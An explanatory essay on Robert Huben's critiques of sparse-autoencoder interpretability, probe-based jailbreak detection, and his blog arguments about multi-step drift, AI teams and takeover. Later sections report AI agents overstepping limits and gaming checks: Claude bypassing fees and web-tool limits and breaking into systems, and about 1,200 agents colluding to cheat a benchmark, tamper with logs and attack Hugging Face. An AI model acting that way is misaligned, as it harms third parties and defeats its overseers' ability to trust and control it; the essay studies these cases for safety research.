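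Huben's first criticism was that Anthropic named features after the texts that activate them most strongly. His example was the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature. Templeton and colleagues had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the label fitted about 1,000 of the feature's activations. The strongest were essentially all about the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Reading the graph of these ratings by eye, Huben estimated that the label fitted only at very high strengths, which made up less than 10 per cent of the activations. At the median, the rating was "irrelevant". He compared the name to calling water "the drowning liquid". Anthropic's team agreed that features become less specific at weaker activations.

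A feature's weak activations don't matter for steering the model, because the researchers choose the strength. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. An alarm, however, has to work with whatever strengths occur naturally. Huben imagined shutting an AI down whenever its code-error feature fires too much. If that feature is like the bridge feature and any activation sets off the alarm, more than nine in ten alarms will be false. A higher threshold removes most of these, but then the alarm misses every real error that activates the feature only weakly.

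It is hard to say how many it would miss, because Anthropic's team had trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present. They did check that the bridge feature fires strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. Huben suggested testing this more systematically by finding every instance of the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" in a large body of text and plotting the feature's strength on each.

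Templeton and colleagues didn't expect very weak activations to mean much, and had seen that rounding them to zero could make features more specific with little loss of accuracy. In the comments, one of Huben's co-authors argued for weighting activations by their strength, because removing weak ones harms the model's predictions less. But the co-author also warned against ignoring weak activations, because a model might represent deception through weak activations of several features at once, and then no single feature would reveal it. Anthropic's experiment with the code-error feature is some evidence against this, since changing one feature was enough to make the model ignore a bug.

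Huben's answer was to hide every activation below about half of its feature's maximum and count the tokens that still have an active feature. If few do, the readable part of the dictionary covers little of what the model is doing.

### Whether a larger dictionary finds the same features

Huben's second criticism was about his usual question of how likely an autoencoder is to find a given important feature. Anthropic had instead measured how often a concept is present when its feature fires.

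Anthropic's appendix of safety-relevant features included 22 from the 1-million-feature dictionary. Huben looked for counterparts among the appendix's features from the 34-million-feature dictionary and found 7. He matched "Villainous plots to take over the world" with "Expressions of desire to seize power", but found no match for nuclear enrichment, phishing or betrayal. He wrote that even if one special feature in Claude would completely solve alignment, finding it might depend on the random seed used in training, or the method might be biased against it.

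A commenter replied that the published lists probably weren't exhaustive, and was 80 per cent confident that access to Anthropic's full browser would turn up matches for at least some of the missing features. Huben found this plausible, but some pairs matched so neatly that he doubted Anthropic had picked features at random.

The count of 7 out of 22 is weak evidence. The commenter's explanation fits how Templeton and colleagues searched. They mostly wrote prompts about a topic and looked at which features fired, so a feature may be missing from the list because nobody tried the right prompt. Matching features by description also takes judgement. For example, the appendix lists a scam-email feature from the 34-million-feature dictionary, which Huben didn't count as a match for phishing. Features also split as dictionaries grow; one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became eleven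 in the largest.

Huben wrote that Anthropic hadn't addressed his question, but the paper contains better evidence for his worry than his own count. Cunningham tested how complete the dictionaries were. Sonnet can name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. Across several other categories, such as chemical elements and animals, the missing concepts tended to be rare. The team estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens gets its own feature only in a dictionary with about a billion working features. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding everything, although a concept without its own feature may still be spread over several others.

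Huben's co-author suggested training the autoencoder on many texts that contain the concept of interest. An autoencoder they had trained only on chess data had found only chess features. Huben shared the intuition and asked whether anyone had tested it properly. Such training might help with known dangers, but it requires knowing what to look for.

In *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, from June 2023, Huben measured the share of features that recurred in a larger dictionary, without relying on anyone's list or descriptions. The share fell from over 90 per cent with 256 features to under 25 per cent with 4,096.

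Bricken and colleagues later suspected a partial link between the features that didn't recur and a cluster of features in their own autoencoders that each fired only about once in 10 million tokens. Almost none of the features in this cluster were interpretable, and they seemed to be by-products of training, which suggests that much of what failed to recur was junk. Anthropic's larger dictionaries had a lot of junk too. The share of features that never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens rose from 2 per cent in the smallest dictionary to 65 per cent in the largest.

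Few features recurred in the 4,096-feature dictionary, much like the 7 out of 22 that recurred for Claude, and both dictionaries had about 30 or more features per dimension. But the 2023 figure includes dead features, while people could describe the meaning of all 22 of Anthropic's. So if the Claude figure is right, it would be more worrying.

### The puzzle over neurons

Huben was also confused by a test of whether the features were just copies of neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 per cent of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3, so they concluded that most features have no strongly correlated neuron.

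Huben thought a correlation of 0.3 was "insanely large". When he simulated unrelated features and neurons, even the best match stayed below 0.02. A rough calculation supports this. Over 100,000 tokens, chance correlations are typically around 1/√100,000, or 0.003, and the largest among 240,000 neurons should be about five times that.

His co-author's explanation was that some neurons already respond to a single concept, so the autoencoder should find those concepts too. The co-author also expected strong correlations with a few unusually large dimensions of the residual stream, but Anthropic reported none. Huben said this would make sense if Sonnet had such dimensions.

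Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Features and neurons respond to the same text, so a feature for French will correlate far above chance with any neuron that is somewhat more active on French text. But a correlation of 0.3 means the neuron accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in the feature. Huben was right that features and neurons are related, though Anthropic was also right that features aren't copies of neurons.

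### Practical tests in 2025 and 2026

Templeton and colleagues said that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested something close to Huben's alarm. They tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2, an open Google model. Some requests included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The team trained detectors on one set of jailbreaks and tested them on another.

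A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature was much worse and couldn't fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 features could fit them, but it still did distinctly worse than the probe on new jailbreaks, where the team had expected autoencoders to have an advantage. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the raw activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information.

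The team couldn't tell whether the autoencoder had missed the concept of harmful intent or the model has no single concept of it. Joseph Bloom had raised the same uncertainty about Othello. Either way, the dictionary lacked the feature the alarm needed. Because of this and similar results elsewhere, the team lowered the priority of autoencoder research.

Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar result across many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Probes on autoencoder features sometimes beat ordinary methods on a single dataset, but adding these probes to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team described being repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared when they found a stronger baseline.

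Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought DeepMind's experiment was a poor test of autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better detectors, because the experiment tests whether a detector generalises better when it uses only a few concepts. He sees more promise in problems where researchers can't get data that isolates the unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, his team removed a classifier's reliance on gender by picking out the gender features, without using data labelled by gender. Marks accepted that this result was less impressive after deleting gendered words from the text also turned out to work well. He also agreed that people who had hoped for enumerative safety should now be much less optimistic about autoencoders.

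The case for autoencoders is stronger when nobody knows in advance what to look for, as Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in their ICML 2026 position paper. Smith and colleagues' autoencoder, for example, led them to notice that only the harmless requests in their data contained questions, so a detector could have scored well just by checking for question marks. But Kantamneni's team found flaws of this kind with simpler methods as well.

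The evidence on steering is mixed. Templeton and colleagues took seven cases where steering with a feature had worked and tried to get the same effect with a direction computed from one or two pairs of examples. The computed direction worked about as well in two cases and failed in five. Features therefore have an advantage when examples are scarce, though the team had selected cases where the feature worked.

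*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, reports a comparison less favourable to autoencoders. On a benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in, directions taken straight from the activations scored 84.5 and autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not be the only reason for the gap.

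The survey separates four claims: that an autoencoder recovers the right features, that people can interpret them, that the model uses them, and that they are useful for some task. Evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for another. Recovery can be fragile even on artificial data with known features. In one experiment with 128 true features, an autoencoder that kept the 20 strongest features on each input recovered 98.4 per cent of the true ones, but one that kept 50 recovered only 23.4 per cent.

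Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. They think an autoencoder is more worthwhile when researchers want a reusable list of features for discovery or for many different questions. A probe can therefore serve as Huben's alarm if somebody has labelled examples of the behaviour it should catch. Researchers have no such examples for a form of deception that nobody has seen yet, and an autoencoder that misses rare concepts may not have a feature for it either.

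## Huben's blog and his wider arguments about AI risk

An alarm inside a model is most useful when the model's behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do next. Huben wrote about this on his blog, *From AI to ZI*, in the spring and summer of 2023, before most of his work on sparse autoencoders.

Between 25 May and 14 July he published a question about how well chatbots behave, two posts on sparse autoencoders, and two arguments about how AI could become dangerous. He then posted nothing on the blog until November, and the 2023 paper came out during the gap. On 1 November he marked the blog's first year with "Twelve Months in AI Safety". He opened it by claiming that the field had been "totally transformed" in that time. In December he wrote a short post to explain his irregular writing. His 2024 posts range from 200 words on why transformers are a good design to the long Othello report.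 He labelled one of them, "The Hidden Scratchpad", a short, off-the-cuff post to build intuition. As of November 2025 the newest post on the blog was his June 2024 review of Anthropic's work, although he put the clustering study on LessWrong in October 2024.

### Whether models already behave well in ordinary use

Huben asked about two training methods in *Is behavioral safety “solved” in non-adversarial conditions* (May 2023). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, a model judges answers against written principles, and its judgements replace much of the human rating.

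Huben defined a behaviourally safe AI as one that doesn't do obviously bad things such as lying, stealing or breaking the law, a definition he adapted from the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. He defined non-adversarial conditions as those in which a typical user acts in good faith, uses the AI in an approved way and follows simple rules. He considered the problem solved if failures happen "vanishingly rarely" or are easy to patch.

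Huben's first, gut answer was yes. The main exception he knew of was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which had behaved aggressively towards users in February 2023. The widely accepted explanation was that Microsoft had released it without RLHF. Every later example he had heard of came from people trying to break a model. He thought a yes would be a critical milestone but that problems would remain, because a model that works as intended could still fail under attack or have hidden plans despite behaving well.

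A commenter called RicG answered "obviously no", arguing that OpenAI had meant RLHF to make its GPT models say true things, but they said false things so often that the failure had a name, hallucination. This changed Huben's mind. He would trust a current model to be friendly to his grandmother, but he feared she would learn false things from it. He suspected he had overlooked hallucinations because he didn't use language models where accuracy was critical.

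Another commenter objected that a model lies only if it knows that what it says is false, and saw no evidence that GPT models knew this. The commenter thought it was better evidence against RLHF that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy less well after the training than before. RicG replied that human raters can't check every fact, so the training rewards answers that are merely believable. He also described GPT-4 denying any knowledge of a subject and then, when pressed, writing four paragraphs about it. Huben thought hallucinations burdened users enough to count as unsafe whether or not they were lies.

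Stealing and law-breaking were also on Huben's list, but a chatbot in 2023 had little opportunity for either. By 2026 models were acting on the web. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal.

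Getting around a fee is close to what Huben meant by stealing. Evaluations often put a model under unusual pressure, but internal use by a company's staff is about as close to good-faith use as possible. These cases count against answering yes, unless they are extremely rare.

How rare such behaviour seems depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases that were more serious, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The company found three of them in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests where it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the same four cases at that level of severity, or one in 120 million. The second figure makes the behaviour look rarer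 because it includes transcripts in which Claude had no internet access and so couldn't have broken into anyone's system. The first comes from hacking tests in which Claude ran without its usual safeguards and had been told that it was in a simulation, so neither figure is the rate for Huben's typical user. One of his commenters had also asked why frequency alone should decide the matter, when a rare failure can do great harm.

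As for patching, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. That protects other people's websites during testing, but it can't be the fix for a customer who needs the model to use the web.

### Plans that take many steps

In mid-July 2023 Huben argued that safety research paid too much attention to a language model's next token. A model performs an operation, F, that adds one token to a sequence (x₁, …, xₙ). People use the model by applying F repeatedly, so the relevant operation is Fᵏ, or F applied k times. Each output becomes part of the next input, and the model can become more or less safe over successive steps.

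Huben's example is a 100-step plan for world domination, written by a model that would agree to any one step 1 per cent of the time. If the refusals are independent, the chance of completing the plan is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. If instead the first unsafe step puts the model into an "unsafe mode", in which it carries out every later step, the chance is 1 per cent. The refusal rate for a first step is the same in both cases, so a test of single answers can't distinguish them.

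Huben proposed dividing the possible sequences of tokens into safe and unsafe regions, then asking whether a model tends to drift from one into the other and whether it stays in the unsafe region once there. A simple calculation shows why both matter. If the model has a chance p of moving from safe to unsafe at each step, and a chance q of moving back, then in the long run it spends a fraction p/(p + q) of its time in the unsafe region. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.09, that is a tenth of the time. If p stays the same but q is 0, a model that starts in the safe region has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of entering the unsafe one within 100 steps, and it will eventually enter it and stay there.

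He also wanted researchers to look for text that moves a model between the regions. Text that makes a safe model unsafe is an attack, and text that makes an unsafe model safe could correct it during use.

Huben expected drift because of simulator theory, the idea that a language model infers what kind of writer produced the text so far and continues in that role. Once a model has deceived someone, the text is evidence that its writer is a deceiver, so the model would be more likely to deceive again. Honest text would have the opposite effect. A related hypothesis, the "Waluigi effect", holds that a model playing a well-behaved character can switch to playing the character's opposite and will then tend to stay in that role. Huben didn't endorse it, but pointed out that it can be restated as a testable claim about p and q.

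### Teams of AIs

Ten days earlier he had argued that the most powerful agents in a world with superintelligent AI will be teams. He drew on human society, where winning a war, building a successful company or eradicating smallpox takes many people. People are more powerful when they work together, he argued, even if 100 of them are only ten times as powerful as one. He expected that, however intelligent one AI is, several working together would be more intelligent still, and he counted several copies of one model as a team.

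An AI, though, might be able to make itself much smarter, which people can't easily do. Huben considered the objection that AIs will never form teams if self-improvement always gives a better return on computing power than a bigger team. He replied that running a model is far cheaper than training one. By his estimate, a year of continuous output from GPT-4 cost about $4,500, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the cost of training it at $100 million. Running two hundred copies would cost $900,000 a year, less than 1 per cent of the training cost. An AI could therefore spend nearly its whole budget on training its successor and still afford a team, which might even find ways to make the training cheaper. Huben also replied that a single AI makes far fewer decisions per second than a team, and that many good decisions can be worth more than a few great ones.

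These replies make it hard to believe that AIs would never work in teams, but they don't show how much stronger a team would be than its best member. Human teams gain a lot from combining people who know different things, whereas copies of one model have the same knowledge and blind spots.

Huben concluded that AI might take over without any single AI being in charge. He expected something more like corporations or governments than a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world under one decision-making agency. There would be management overhead, members who pursue their own aims, and perhaps mutinies. He didn't think this reduced the risk of a takeover much. The analogy he started from supports him, because human organisations have all these problems and still overpower individuals.

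In July 2026, a large number of OpenAI's AI agents teamed up without permission and used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI evaluator METR reported on the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Cotra and Greenblatt were among the investigators. Greenblatt (2026) put the number of agents at about 1,200, each in its own sandbox, an environment that should have kept it isolated. Most or all of them were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on the whole benchmark. They then spent days researching together how to get the scorer to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

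This is good evidence for Huben's expectation that AIs will work together when it helps them. OpenAI was already running the copies, so they needed only a way to communicate. It is unknown whether the team achieved more than one agent could have with the same total computing power.

The agents also disagreed in some of the ways Huben predicted. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion of the investigation praised one agent that stayed away because it considered the activity malicious, and another that vetoed a plan to manipulate people. The second agent had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and uploaded a malicious dataset. The attack still went ahead. One refusal can stop a plan that needs every step, but a team may need only one willing member to carry out a harmful act. If each of 1,200 agents independently refused such an act 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them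 refused would be about six in a million.

The incident also bears on the idea of an unsafe mode. Agents that had seen an answer by an unintended route expected the scorer to fail them even if their answer was correct, and some apparently regarded themselves as "poisoned". According to one commenter, other agents recruited the poisoned agents, along with agents that had nearly used up their budgets. So an early violation does seem to have made later ones more likely. Huben attributed this effect to models imitating their own earlier text, but the poisoned agents had less to lose, which seems to explain the later violations without imitation.

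Commenters noted that the investigators could study only the week of 7 to 13 July, had to keep to seven questions, and couldn't query the model behind most of the activity. OpenAI could redact their report. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts, at a cost of about $400,000 at list prices, and found that it tended to sympathise with the agents. One commenter worried that in future no single transcript would reveal that agents were coordinating. The kind of alarm Huben imagined would have the same difficulty, because it would monitor one model's activations at a time.

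### Scored forecasts

In December 2023 Huben checked the forecasts he had made nine months earlier, in *Rating my AI predictions* (2023). Seven had resolved.

| Forecast for the end of 2023 | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT can generate images | 70% | Right |
| OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft announce no production-ready language model with video | 90% | Right |
| All public language models that accept audio turn it into text first | 90% | Wrong |
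| All public language models that accept images process the image itself, not a caption | 70% | Right |
| At least one public language model uses a quick lookup tool, as Bing Chat does | 95% | Right |
| ChatGPT uses such a tool | 70% | Right |
| No public product carries out financial transactions for its user | 90% | Right |

His Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.1575. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The audio forecast accounts for almost three-quarters of his total error. Google's Gemini proved it wrong, and Huben blamed his wording, because he had written "all" while thinking "most" and so one company could make the forecast false.

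He also thought he had been too cautious, because the other six forecasts all came true. But if his probabilities were exactly right, he should have expected 5.75 of the seven to come true. There was a 26 per cent chance that those six would all succeed, so their success doesn't show that he was too cautious. Seven forecasts are too few to reveal anything but a large error in his calibration.

Wording also affected one of the unresolved forecasts. Huben had given a 70 per cent chance that more than a year would pass between the first public language model with tools and one that could "arbitrarily write and execute code". A commenter who worked at the search company You.com pointed out that the company's AI agent already ran Python code, though in a sandbox with limited resources. Huben replied, as Robert_AIZI, that the word "arbitrarily" had saved him, and admitted that he had not foreseen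 this middle ground.
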